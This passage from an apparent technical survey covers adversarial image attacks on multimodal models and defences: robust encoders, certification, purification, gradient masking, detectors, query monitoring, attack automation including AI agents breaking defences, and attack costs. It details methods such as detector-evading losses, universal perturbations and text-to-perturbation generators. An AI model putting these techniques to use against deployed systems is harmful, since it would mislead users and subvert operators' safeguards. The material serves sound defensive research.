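A classifier that adds up the faint features gets a sum of +10 or −10 and is always right. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.02 can move the sum by 20, which reverses every answer. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack, because the attacker can only reduce a value of 1 to 0.98. Ordinary training favours the first classifier, while adversarial training favours the second, which is ten percentage points less accurate on clean pictures.

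Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues call these faint features useful but not robust. How much accuracy a real model loses when it is made robust depends on how much it relies on such features for that accuracy and on whether it can learn more robust ones instead.

### Robust encoders in multimodal models

A developer can apply adversarial training to the encoder alone or to the whole model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared several approaches on the open model LLaVA.

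The option that takes the least compute is a plug-in encoder such as FARE, the method from *Robust CLIP*. FARE starts from a CLIP encoder and trains it to keep the embeddings of perturbed images close to the original encoder's embeddings of the clean images. A developer can swap the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest. Malik and colleagues argue that having to imitate CLIP limits how robust the encoder can become.

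They instead used an encoder trained from the start, at very large scale, on perturbed images and captions. Because this encoder had its own embedding space, they trained LLaVA's connector and language model to work with it. In another version, they also used perturbed images when training those two parts.

The table shows average results on two captioning datasets and four question datasets, under the strongest attack at ε = 8. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption matches captions people wrote for the same picture.

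| Encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| Plug-in encoder (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Robustly pretrained encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus adversarial training of the other parts | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Under attack, the pretrained encoder beat FARE by 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points, and it also did better on clean images. The most robust version still lost about two fifths of its question-answering accuracy when attacked.

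The new encoder had far more adversarial training than FARE and was also free to depart from CLIP's embeddings, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of these changes. Another result suggests that the training matters more. An encoder trained on perturbed ImageNet pictures without captions was equally free to depart from CLIP, but under attack it scored 7.3 on captions and 10.1% on questions, which is worse than FARE. That encoder was also smaller, so the evidence is not conclusive.

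Adversarial training failed when Malik and colleagues applied it to a LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP encoder. It lowered the caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8, and under the strongest attack the model scored zero with or without it. The encoder's weights were fixed, so the language model had to learn from embeddings that the perturbations had already moved far from their clean values.

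Adding a robust encoder to a fragile one also adds little robustness, because an attacker can target whichever encoder is easier to fool. Under a weaker attack at ε = 8 on the COCO captioning dataset, a model with a robust encoder scored 75.6, one with ordinary CLIP scored 8.4, and one with both encoders scored 10.9.

The effect on clean-image accuracy varied by task. On questions about text in pictures, accuracy fell from 42.9% with CLIP to 31.0% with FARE and 39.0% with the pretrained encoder. A larger pretrained encoder reached 42.3% and nearly matched CLIP's caption score, so a bigger model and more data can prevent much of the loss. On questions about whether an object is present in a picture, all the robust models did somewhat worse than the original.

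These tests were adaptive, meaning that the attacks took the defence into account. The attacker had each defended model's weights and computed gradients through the whole model. The strongest attack also tried several reference answers for each picture and repeated the search at higher numerical precision when the first attempt failed. It reduced FARE's accuracy on questions at ε = 8 to 14.2%, compared with 25.9% under a simpler attack. An attack based on Carlini and Wagner's loss gave results consistent with the simpler attack's. All of these attacks rely on gradients, and a search without them might do better, as the Square Attack did against the digit classifier described earlier.

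Targeted attacks were designed to make the model produce a chosen sentence, such as a request to reset a password. They succeeded almost every time on the original LLaVA, and most of the time on FARE at ε = 8. They mostly failed on the models with the pretrained encoder, though the test used only 25 images with three sentences each.

Robust encoders also make transfer attacks harder. In another test on COCO, perturbations computed at ε = 8 on a model with ordinary CLIP cut its caption score from 126.5 to 2.0, but lowered the score of a model with FARE only from 117.9 to 114.1. An attacker who has only ordinary surrogates may therefore struggle against a closed model with a robust encoder. However, these perturbations came from a single surrogate, and the best transfer attacks combine several.

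### Proving that no attack exists

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change a model's answer to a given input. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, a 2023 paper, explains that this guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses. Failed attacks can't prove that a model is safe, because somebody may find one that works.

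The most scalable way to obtain certificates is randomised smoothing. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, describe it for a classifier f. The system adds random noise to the picture many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. The noise for each colour value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has a probability p above one half, no change with an L2 norm below

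R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can make another label win. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the values lies.

Suppose σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "stop sign". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which the attacker pushes the cloud of noisy copies straight towards the boundary with another label. After a push of length r, the share of copies still labelled "stop sign" is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, this minimum is 91% after a push of 0.25, 63% after 0.5 and 50% after 0.58. A small push can change the label the classifier gives one copy, but it can't move most of the copies across the boundary.

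A radius of 0.58 is much smaller than the perturbations used in attacks on multimodal models. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by 8 brightness steps gives an L2 norm of about 12.2, or 21 times the certified radius. If the attacker changes all values equally, the certificate covers a change of less than half a step per value. Certifying a norm of 12.2 with the same p would require a σ of 5.2, and no classifier could recognise anything in a picture with that much noise, because its standard deviation would be five times the whole range from black to white.

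The system also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, and it uses a cautious lower bound, so more copies can give a larger certified radius. If all the copies get the same label and a 0.1% risk of error is permitted, 1,000 copies give a radius of 0.62 in this example and 10,000 give 0.80. Researchers have usually used tens or hundreds of thousands of copies, which is impractical when each one needs a full answer from a large model. Seferis and colleagues calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer can be enough with little loss.

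### Certificates for open-ended answers

Randomised smoothing counts votes for labels, which is difficult when a multimodal model answers in sentences. If each different sentence counts as a separate label, a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has about 10^94 possible 20-token answers. Noisy copies of one beach photograph might produce "a dog on a beach", "a dog running by the sea" and dozens of other versions. No sentence would then get more than half the votes, so the system could not issue a certificate even though the answers agree on what the photograph shows.

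Seferis and colleagues group the answers before counting them. For content moderation, a second model sorts them into harmful and harmless. If a robot has a fixed list of commands, such as "open gripper", those commands can serve as labels. For general questions, a language model checks whether each new answer means the same as an earlier one.

Each certificate then covers only the distinctions that the grouping preserves, so an answer certified as "harmless" may still describe the wrong object. The certificate also applies to only one prompt, and it shows that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

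The model that groups the answers can make mistakes too. Seferis and colleagues consider two groups and a judge that errs equally often in both directions, at a rate e below one half. If the winning group has a measured share of at least q, its true share is at least

(q − e) / (1 − 2e)

With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, this is 0.85/0.9, or about 0.94. Balanced errors make the vote look closer than it is, so the uncorrected 0.9 still gives a valid certificate.

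This result depends on the judge's errors being balanced. Suppose the judge recognises every matching answer but also accepts 20% of those that do not match. If 45% of the answers match, the measured share is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.56, so the system could certify an answer that does not have a majority. The judges of harmful content described earlier had very unequal error rates, so a developer would need to measure both kinds of error before relying on a certificate.

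### Cleaning the picture

A company can also leave the model unchanged and try to remove the perturbation before the model receives the picture, for example with JPEG compression.

Diffusion purification is a stronger method, which uses an image generator trained to remove noise. It first mixes the picture x with random noise z,

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

and the generator then removes the noise step by step. The number a starts at 1 and falls as the amount of noise t increases. At a = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, on the scale from −1 to 1 that diffusion models commonly use. A perturbation with ε = 16 is at most 0.12 on that scale, so the noise largely drowns it. Faint details of the original picture disappear as well, and the generator fills them in with something plausible.

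Zhao and colleagues tested both methods against M-Attack-V2 at ε = 16. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

| Cleaning step | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG compression | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Light diffusion purification | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Heavy diffusion purification | 7% | 6% | 8% |

JPEG compression hardly helped except on Gemini. Heavy purification stopped almost all the attacks, but Zhao and colleagues note that it comes close to regenerating the image. They measured only whether the attacker's target appeared in the description, so the results don't show how well the models could still describe the original image. A system that reads receipts could not use a cleaning step that might redraw an $18 total as $13.

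These three models are now old, but Jia and colleagues tested six cleaning methods on newer ones. The table shows average success rates on six GPT, Claude and Gemini models from 2026, with 100 image pairs per model.

| Cleaning step | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 55.7% | 80.3% |
| Reducing each colour to 16 levels | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Smoothing by total-variation minimisation | 49.5% | 73.7% |
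| ComDefend, a learned compression method | 37.0% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 34.3% | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a learned purification method | 29.7% | 58.7% |

The median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a 3 by 3 block, worked almost as well as the learned methods. But IAU-FOA succeeded nearly as often against the best defence as the older M-Attack-V2 did with no defence. Neither attack was designed to survive these defences.

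Adding a little random noise is another simple defence. Malik and colleagues found that it raised the ordinary LLaVA model's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models, and largely preserved its accuracy on clean images. The noise moved the embeddings of perturbed images closer to those of the originals, raising their average similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. In Malik and colleagues' own robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so there was little to correct.

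This test was partly adaptive. The attacker knew the system would add noise and averaged the loss over many noisy copies, but did not know the exact noise used for each picture. Malik and colleagues say the noise does not help against a fully adaptive attacker with white-box access, so they recommend it only as a practical defence against attackers who know less.

They also tested prompts that warn the model about possible perturbations. These prompts hardly helped models with an ordinary encoder, although an earlier study, which used a weaker attack, had found that changing the prompt improved robustness.

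### Defences that only hide the gradient

An attack may fail because the model resists it or because the gradient is misleading. The second case, the gradient masking described earlier, can make a weak defence look strong.

Reducing each colour to 16 levels is a simple example. The levels are 17 steps apart, so a brightness of 120 becomes 119. Changing it to 121 still gives 119, so the gradient is zero. But changing it to 128 gives 136, so a change of 8 steps becomes one of 17. An attacker who relies on the exact gradient learns nothing, although the model is still sensitive to the pixel.

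Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three causes of this problem and a way around each:

- Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real step forwards but uses a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.
- Some defences change the input at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random versions.
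- Some defences pass the input through a very long calculation, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient stays usable.

Of nine defences from one 2018 conference, seven relied on such effects. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

Defences should therefore be tested against adaptive attacks, but such tests are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them this way. Each defence needed its own tailored attack. The researchers thought this tailoring could not be automated, but AI agents have since begun to do some of it.

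Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated completely, is the clearest case of a defence that looked strong and fell.

The measured robustness of diffusion purification has fallen more gradually. The gradient through its many denoising steps takes a lot of compute to calculate and is prone to vanish or explode, and the noise makes the result random. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, published in 2023, found that plain PGD was more effective against diffusion purification than AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences.

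Later that year, *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) added a loss at intermediate denoising steps to keep the gradient useful. Compared with the best earlier attacks, it lowered robust accuracy by more than 20% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and more than 10% on ImageNet at ε = 4. *ADBM* (2024) still judged the adaptive tests of DiffPure, the best-known purification method, insufficient. Its own test computed the full gradient through all the steps and averaged it over many random runs. These studies of image classifiers showed that purification was weaker than it first seemed but still gave some protection.

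The tests of cleaning on commercial models were much less demanding, because neither attack accounted for the cleaning step. An attacker could include compression or purification in the search for a perturbation, as Aichberger and colleagues did with resizing. Without access to the closed model, however, the attacker would have to guess which cleaning method the company uses and hope that the perturbation transfers. A secret cleaning step may therefore help for a while, but its measured benefit could shrink once attackers prepare for it.

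Some warning signs of gradient masking can be detected without a special attack. If a gradient-free attack succeeds more often than PGD under the same perturbation budget, the gradient is probably misleading. The success rate should also reach 100% when the budget is unlimited, because the attacker can then replace the whole picture, so a lower rate means the attack itself is failing.

### Detectors

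A detector tries to recognise perturbed inputs so that the system can reject them or send them to a person. It may be a separate classifier or a check on how the model behaves. Malik and colleagues found that, in the ordinary LLaVA model, adding noise moved the embeddings of perturbed pictures much further than those of clean ones, so a large shift could be one warning sign.

False alarms are a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million pictures, of which 100 are perturbed, and its detector catches 95% of the perturbed pictures but also flags 1% of the clean ones. The detector raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. The service could require a second check before a risky action, but it could hardly reject every flagged picture.

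An attacker who knows the detector can also try to fool it along with the model. If D(x) is the detector's score for suspicion, a targeted attack can minimise

L(F(x + δ), t) + λ · D(x + δ)

where t is the chosen answer and λ sets how much avoiding detection matters. Carlini and Wagner (2017) used new loss functions to defeat ten proposed detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. A detector still makes the attacker's task harder, because the perturbation has to satisfy two conditions within the same budget. Researchers can judge how much harder only by testing it with an attack of this kind.

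### Monitoring repeated queries

A company can detect query attacks by comparing pictures with each other rather than examining each one separately, because these attacks send thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. The service can store a compact fingerprint of each picture, compare new pictures with recent ones from the same account, and block the account after too many close matches. A limit of 50 matches would stop an attack that needs 11,550 queries almost immediately. The attacker could spread the queries over many accounts or vary the pictures more, but both make the search harder.

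This kind of monitoring cannot detect an attack computed elsewhere, such as the transfer attacks M-Attack-V2 and IAU-FOA, because the company receives only the finished picture. If the attacker posts the picture on a web page, it may even arrive from the account of an innocent user whose agent visited the page.

An attack that combines both methods can also stay below the limit. The one on Google Cloud Vision averaged 2.9 queries per image and would have done so. Monitoring could still catch an attacker who tests many versions of the same picture on the service to find one that transfers.

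## Degrees of automation, from search scripts to AI agents

A program computes every adversarial perturbation, so all these attacks are automated to some extent, but they differ in how much work they leave to a person. Suppose an attacker has made a model describe a photograph of a receipt as a dog on a beach. The attacker may then want to use another photograph, make the model give a different false description, or get past a new defence. The table shows what each change requires.

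| Degree of automation | New photograph | New false description | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search script | Run a new search | Run a new search | An expert adapts the attack |
| Universal perturbation | Add the same perturbation | Run a new search | An expert adapts the attack |
| Trained generator | Add the same perturbation | Request another perturbation | An expert adapts and retrains the generator |
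| AI agent | Depends on the attack the agent writes | Depends on the attack the agent writes | The agent adapts the attack |

### A new search for each image

M-Attack-V2 is a search script. A person chooses the photograph, the target image, the budget, the surrogates and the loss, and the program searches for the perturbation. Attacking 1,000 photographs means running the search 1,000 times, which takes computing time but no further decisions.

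Each search is tailored to one photograph, so the perturbation it finds can be very effective on that photograph, as M-Attack-V2 showed on commercial models, but it seldom works on others. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, took perturbations that the original M-Attack had computed for some photographs and added them to others. The success rate on GPT-4o fell from 91.2% to 3.4%.

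### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation, such as the burst of sound that silences Whisper, also works on inputs the attacker has never seen. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described such perturbations for image classifiers in 2017. In a targeted version, the attacker looks for the δ that solves

minimise the average over x and F of L(F(x + δ), t), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here, x stands for any photograph, F for any model the attacker wants to fool, and t for the chosen target. Nobody can compute this average over all photographs and closed models, so the attacker uses a small sample of photographs and several surrogate models.

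An invented example with two pixels and three photographs shows why a shared perturbation is weaker. The first two rows show how much brightening each pixel by one step changes the attacker's score. The last two rows show the total gain with a budget of 8.

| | Photograph A | Photograph B | Photograph C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening pixel 1 by one step | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Brightening pixel 2 by one step | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
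| Gain from the best separate perturbation | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Gain from the best shared perturbation | 0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

The best shared perturbation brightens pixel 1 and darkens pixel 2, because these changes help most on average. For photograph A, the two effects cancel out. A universal perturbation must therefore use patterns that help the attack on most photographs.

Lu and colleagues tested how well this works on commercial models. For each of 100 target images, they used their method, TarVRoM-Attack, to compute one perturbation from 20 photographs with a budget of 16, then added it to 30 new photographs. The table shows how often the models' descriptions of the new photographs resembled the target, counting a similarity score above 0.3 as a success.

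| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, reused on new photographs | 3.4% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| UnivIntruder, which uses a text target | 17.9% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Targeted version of the 2017 method | 38.0% | 36.8% | 8.7% |
| TarVRoM-Attack | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |

TarVRoM-Attack beat the best earlier universal method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0, but by only 5 on Claude. Its success rate on GPT-4o was still about 30 points lower than M-Attack's when M-Attack ran a new search for each photograph. The descriptions were often only loosely related to the target. On GPT-4o, 52.0% matched at least one of the target's three keywords, and 9.9% matched all three.

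Using more photographs in the search makes the perturbation work far more often on new ones. With two photographs, it worked on GPT-4o 95% of the time for those two but 9% for new ones. With 20, it worked 85.5% of the time for the photographs in the search and 61.7% for new ones. The larger set forces the search to find a more general perturbation, because it can't rely on details found in only one or two photographs.

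A new target still requires a new search, but Lu and colleagues shortened it by starting from a perturbation they had computed from many different targets. On new photographs, 50 rounds of search from this starting point succeeded against GPT-4o 54.7% of the time, compared with 52.0% for 300 rounds starting from zero.

### Generators that produce perturbations on request

A trained generator is a neural network that outputs a finished perturbation in a single pass, so it doesn't need a new search for each target. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes one trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images from the web.

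An open encoder turns a target picture into an embedding, and a generator turns that embedding into a perturbation. During training, a program adds the perturbation to several unrelated photographs and computes their new embeddings. It then adjusts the generator to move these embeddings closer to the target's and further from those of other pictures in the batch. The images need no labels because each picture serves as a target.

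The generator's output depends only on the target, so each output is a universal perturbation for one target, which the attacker can add to any photograph. After the main training, Zhang and colleagues trained the generator further on smaller datasets, with additional surrogates, to improve transfer.

The AnyAttack paper reports tests on five open models, with tasks that included matching pictures to captions and writing captions. It also reports a test on two commercial models with 100 target images. Each commercial model received a perturbed image with the target's caption and had to rate the caption as highly, partially or not relevant. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the caption highly or partially relevant for 31% of the images, and GPT-4o mini did for 38%.

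This test is easier for an attack to pass than an open request to describe the picture, because the question already contains the attacker's text and the model only has to find that text partly relevant. But the models seldom accepted a caption by chance. With the older AttackVLM, they called the caption relevant at most 2% of the time.

Later measurements of AnyAttack differ widely. Lu and colleagues found a success rate of about 6% on GPT-4o. In *DarkLLM*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of the generator on the same model and got rates from 7% to 60%. The worst and best versions were fine-tuned on the same dataset with different losses. The loss for the 7% version only drew each perturbed image towards its target, while the loss for the 60% version also pushed it away from other targets. Zhang and colleagues had recommended the first loss for captioning, so even a tool's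 developers may not know which version will work best on a commercial model. Lu and colleagues may have used a version similar to the weakest one, which would explain their low result.

### Turning a written instruction into a perturbation

With AnyAttack, the attacker has to supply a target picture. DarkLLM, the system that Sun and colleagues built, accepts a written instruction, such as a request to make a model identify the image as a pair of stuffed bears. It works in four steps:

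1. A small language model processes the instruction and writes a short reply containing a special token for the kind of attack requested.
2. The program takes the vector that the language model computed for this token, and a small network converts it into an attack embedding.
3. A generator starts with random noise and uses the attack embedding to shape it into a perturbation within the budget.
4. The program adds the perturbation to the photograph.

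During training, the program compared the perturbed image's embedding with the embedding of a target image that matched the instruction. This taught DarkLLM to connect words with perturbations, so a user doesn't need a target image or a new search.

DarkLLM can make a model give a false description chosen by the user or an unspecified wrong one, and it can disrupt segmentation models, which outline the objects in a picture. It can also attack several kinds of model at once. Users can write many different descriptions but cannot request a new kind of attack, such as making an agent click a particular button. That would require designing another loss and training another generator.

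Sun and colleagues tested DarkLLM on 15 models and 13 datasets. The table shows targeted success rates for image descriptions with a budget of 16. DarkLLM's results are for the larger of its two versions, which uses a language model of about 2 billion parameters.

| Model | M-Attack, new search per image | AnyAttack, best version | DarkLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87% | 56% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 60% | 68% |
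| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 59% | 65% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 53% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 44% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 46% | 61% |

On average, DarkLLM succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 53% for AnyAttack and 79% for M-Attack. It trailed M-Attack by only about 4 percentage points on GPT-5-mini but by more than 20 on GPT-4.1. DarkLLM's results also matched the target less closely. On GPT-4o, the average similarity between the model's description and the target was 0.28, compared with 0.47 for M-Attack. Sun and colleagues did not compare DarkLLM with M-Attack-V2, which succeeds more often than M-Attack on most models.

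The other kinds of attack had mixed results. With a budget of 12, DarkLLM's untargeted perturbations spoiled only about 19% of captions, roughly the same as the best earlier universal method. DarkLLM did better against segmentation models. On a large version of Meta's SAM 2, a budget of 10 reduced the average overlap between the model's outlines and the correct ones from 57.2% to 20.2% when the user marked an object with a point. When the user drew a box around the object, which gives the model more information, the overlap fell from 74.9% to 49.5%.

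### Agents that adapt an attack to a defence

Scripts and generators follow a procedure that a person designed. If a defence hides the gradient or changes the input at random, someone has to work out why the attack fails and rewrite it. An AI agent, a language model that can run code and act on the results, could do this work instead.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can break defences against adversarial examples. The researchers used software to find papers on such defences among more than 600,000 research papers, then selected 211 varied defences with public code and tried to run them. Most did not work even after several hours of effort, often because they relied on outdated software. The final benchmark has 51 implementations from 46 papers.

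The benchmark also includes 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which are defences from the research literature rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyse as possible. Comparing results on the two sets shows how much of the difficulty comes from messy research code. All 75 defences protect image classifiers, not multimodal models.

For each defence, the agent receives the source code, a working version of the defended model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It has to return perturbed versions of the images within the budget. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy on these images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. If a classifier labels 90% of the clean images correctly, for example, the agent has to bring its accuracy below 45%. A program can check this without a judge, so the results avoid the scoring problems that affect free-text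 descriptions.

Existing general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built a specialised agent that divides the work into the steps a human expert would take. It first gets the defended model to process an image correctly, then makes the calculation differentiable. Next, it checks that the gradient is useful with the one-step fast gradient sign method, and finally it runs a multi-step attack.

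The table shows how many of the 51 real defences the agent got through at each step with different language models.

| Step completed | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defended model | 12 | 18 | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 9 | 14 | 22 |
| Make the one-step attack work | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Make the multi-step attack work | 5 | 3 | 11 |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in this test, the agent failed to run 20 of the defences correctly, so many failures had little to do with the strength of the defence. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks.

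Other failures show a weaker understanding of the attack itself. In one case, the defence included a step with no useful gradient, and the model invented one that just added up the pixel values. The code ran, but the gradient gave no information about how to fool the classifier. When a defence had a misleading gradient, the agent never correctly identified a fix.

A later version of the paper, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at the ICML machine learning conference, adds results for Claude Opus 4 and for an ensemble of agents. The table combines results from both versions.

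| Agent | Real defences broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest ensemble | 37% | 87% |

The share of real defences broken more than doubled from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4, while the share of exercises broken hardly changed, so a test made only of exercises would not have shown most of this progress. The score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the same in both versions of the paper, which suggests the improvement came from better models rather than an easier test.

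These results may overstate the agents' ability, because some of the defences already had published attacks that the models could have learned from during training. This probably did not help much, since giving a model the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate. Carlini and colleagues also warn that breaking an implementation in the benchmark does not prove that the defence itself is broken, because the implementation may not have used the defence's best settings.

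However, these results come from models released by mid-2025, and AI agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so the 37% figure is probably a low estimate of what current agents can do. Agents have also improved general attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised text attacks that beat more than 30 published methods, mostly by recombining parts of those methods and tuning their settings.

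Breaking these defences differs from attacking a commercial multimodal model. The benchmark's agents had the code and weights of each classifier and could measure their progress exactly. An agent attacking a closed model would have to rely on transfer or queries, and judge success from written answers.

### When an expert has made the important choices

A script can automate running an attack without automating its design. For example, an expert might spend a month choosing surrogate models and a loss function, then publish the finished script. Someone with no knowledge of the subject could then download it and perturb 1,000 photographs.

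An attack's success rate can depend heavily on its design. In Sun and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded 43% of the time with one surrogate, 65% with another and 86% with an ensemble. On GPT-5-mini, the corresponding rates were 26%, 34% and 63%. The choice of loss made an even bigger difference for AnyAttack, which succeeded 7% of the time with one loss and 60% with another.

Building DarkLLM also took expert decisions, although its users only have to write a sentence. When Sun and colleagues first trained it on every kind of attack together, it learned the untargeted attacks much faster than the targeted ones, which made the targeted attacks worse. They fixed this by using separate generators for targeted and untargeted attacks and training the targeted one first. They also had to replace a common loss for attacking segmentation models, because it produced perturbations that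 worked on one version of SAM but transferred poorly to others.

Even the agents in AutoAdvExBench depended on four steps that expert researchers had worked out for them. But the agents still had to understand unfamiliar code and adapt the attack to each defence, which a fixed script cannot do.

A practical test of automation is whether the user can produce another working perturbation without making a technical decision. A finished script or generator passes even if an expert designed it, because the expert's work is done once and can serve many users. DarkLLM passes for image descriptions, since its larger version succeeded at least about 60% of the time on every model in the table without being adjusted for any of them.

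But a tool may stop meeting the test when the models it attacks change. M-Attack succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-5 but only 8% against Claude 4. Zhao and colleagues raised the rate on Claude 4 to 30% by averaging gradients over several crops and adding pictures similar to the target image. Someone who only downloaded the original script would have had to wait for others to make those improvements.

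An agent that could choose new surrogates and losses by itself would remove this dependence on experts. AutoAdvExBench does not show whether agents can do this, because its agents had direct access to the models they attacked and so never needed a surrogate.

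## What an attack costs

An attacker pays some costs once and others with every attempt. If F is the cost of preparing the attack, c the cost of one attempt, n the number of attempts and p the share that succeed, the average cost per success is

(F + nc) / (np)

If an attacker spends $100 on preparation and $1 on each of 50 attempts, and half the attempts succeed, the 25 successes cost $150 in total, or $6 each.

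*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) divides an attacker's costs in the same way. The initial costs, which correspond to F, include learning about the target, training a surrogate model, buying hardware and paying skilled people. An attacker on multimodal models can avoid some of these costs by downloading trained encoders to use as surrogates. Most of the remaining cost is the time of someone who can get research code running, choose a target and test the results.

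The cost of each attempt, c, includes computing, any fee for querying the model, delivery (such as posting a picture or buying an advertisement) and the risk of getting caught. Samsinger and colleagues point out that a failed attack can also hurt the attacker, because the defender may learn from it.

Researchers seldom measure the money and effort an attack takes. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2023) reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. Most attack papers counted queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team needed 608 but submitted first. The extra queries may have cost less than the working time needed to avoid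 them.

### The price of computing a perturbation

Zhao and colleagues timed three attacks running on one NVIDIA RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. M-Attack took 22.04 seconds per image, M-Attack-V2 took 24.13 and SSA-CWA, the 2023 method, took 545.80. SSA-CWA is slow because it repeats part of the search within every step.

The timing for M-Attack-V2 used two crops per step, while the main success rates come from runs with ten. Ten crops should take at most about five times as long, or 121 seconds, because the graphics card processes crops in parallel. With two crops, M-Attack-V2 did more than three times as much arithmetic as M-Attack but took only 9% longer.

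At an assumed rental price of $0.40 an hour, 121 seconds on an RTX 4090 cost 1.3 cents, or 2.2 cents per success at a 60% success rate. Actual rental prices are close to the assumed one. CloudRift lists the card at $0.39 an hour, and HPC-AI's *NVIDIA RTX 4090 ALIVE ON CLOUD* lists it from $0.48. The table uses the higher price and the success rates on GPT-6 Astra at a perturbation budget of 16.

| Attack | Time per image | Computing per image | Success rate | Computing per success |
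|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 22 s | 0.3 cents | 40% | 0.7 cents |
| M-Attack-V2, ten crops (estimate) | 121 s | 1.6 cents | 60% | 2.7 cents |
| SSA-CWA | 546 s | 7.3 cents | 11% | 66 cents |

M-Attack-V2 therefore needs about 1/25 as much computation per successful attack as SSA-CWA. Most of the saving comes from its higher success rate, and the rest from its shorter search.

A less visible perturbation costs more per success, because the search takes just as long but fails more often. For M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra, the cost per success rises to 3.7 cents at a perturbation budget of 8 and about 12 cents at a budget of 4. More computation brings diminishing returns. When Zhao and colleagues used eight times as many crops, the success rate on GPT-6 Astra rose only from 62% to 70%, so each success would cost up to seven times as much.

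The original M-Attack is the cheapest in the table if only computing is counted, but each picture also has to reach its target. Assuming delivery costs 10 cents per picture, a success costs 26 cents with M-Attack and 19 cents with M-Attack-V2. M-Attack-V2 becomes cheaper once delivery costs more than about 2.3 cents per picture, because it fails less often and each failure wastes the delivery cost as well as the computing cost.

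The success rate should also count only attacks that achieve what the attacker wants. In the AgentHijack tests, only about a quarter of the harmful commands the models wrote took effect, so each success costs about four times as much if only those commands count.

### Queries and the risk of being caught

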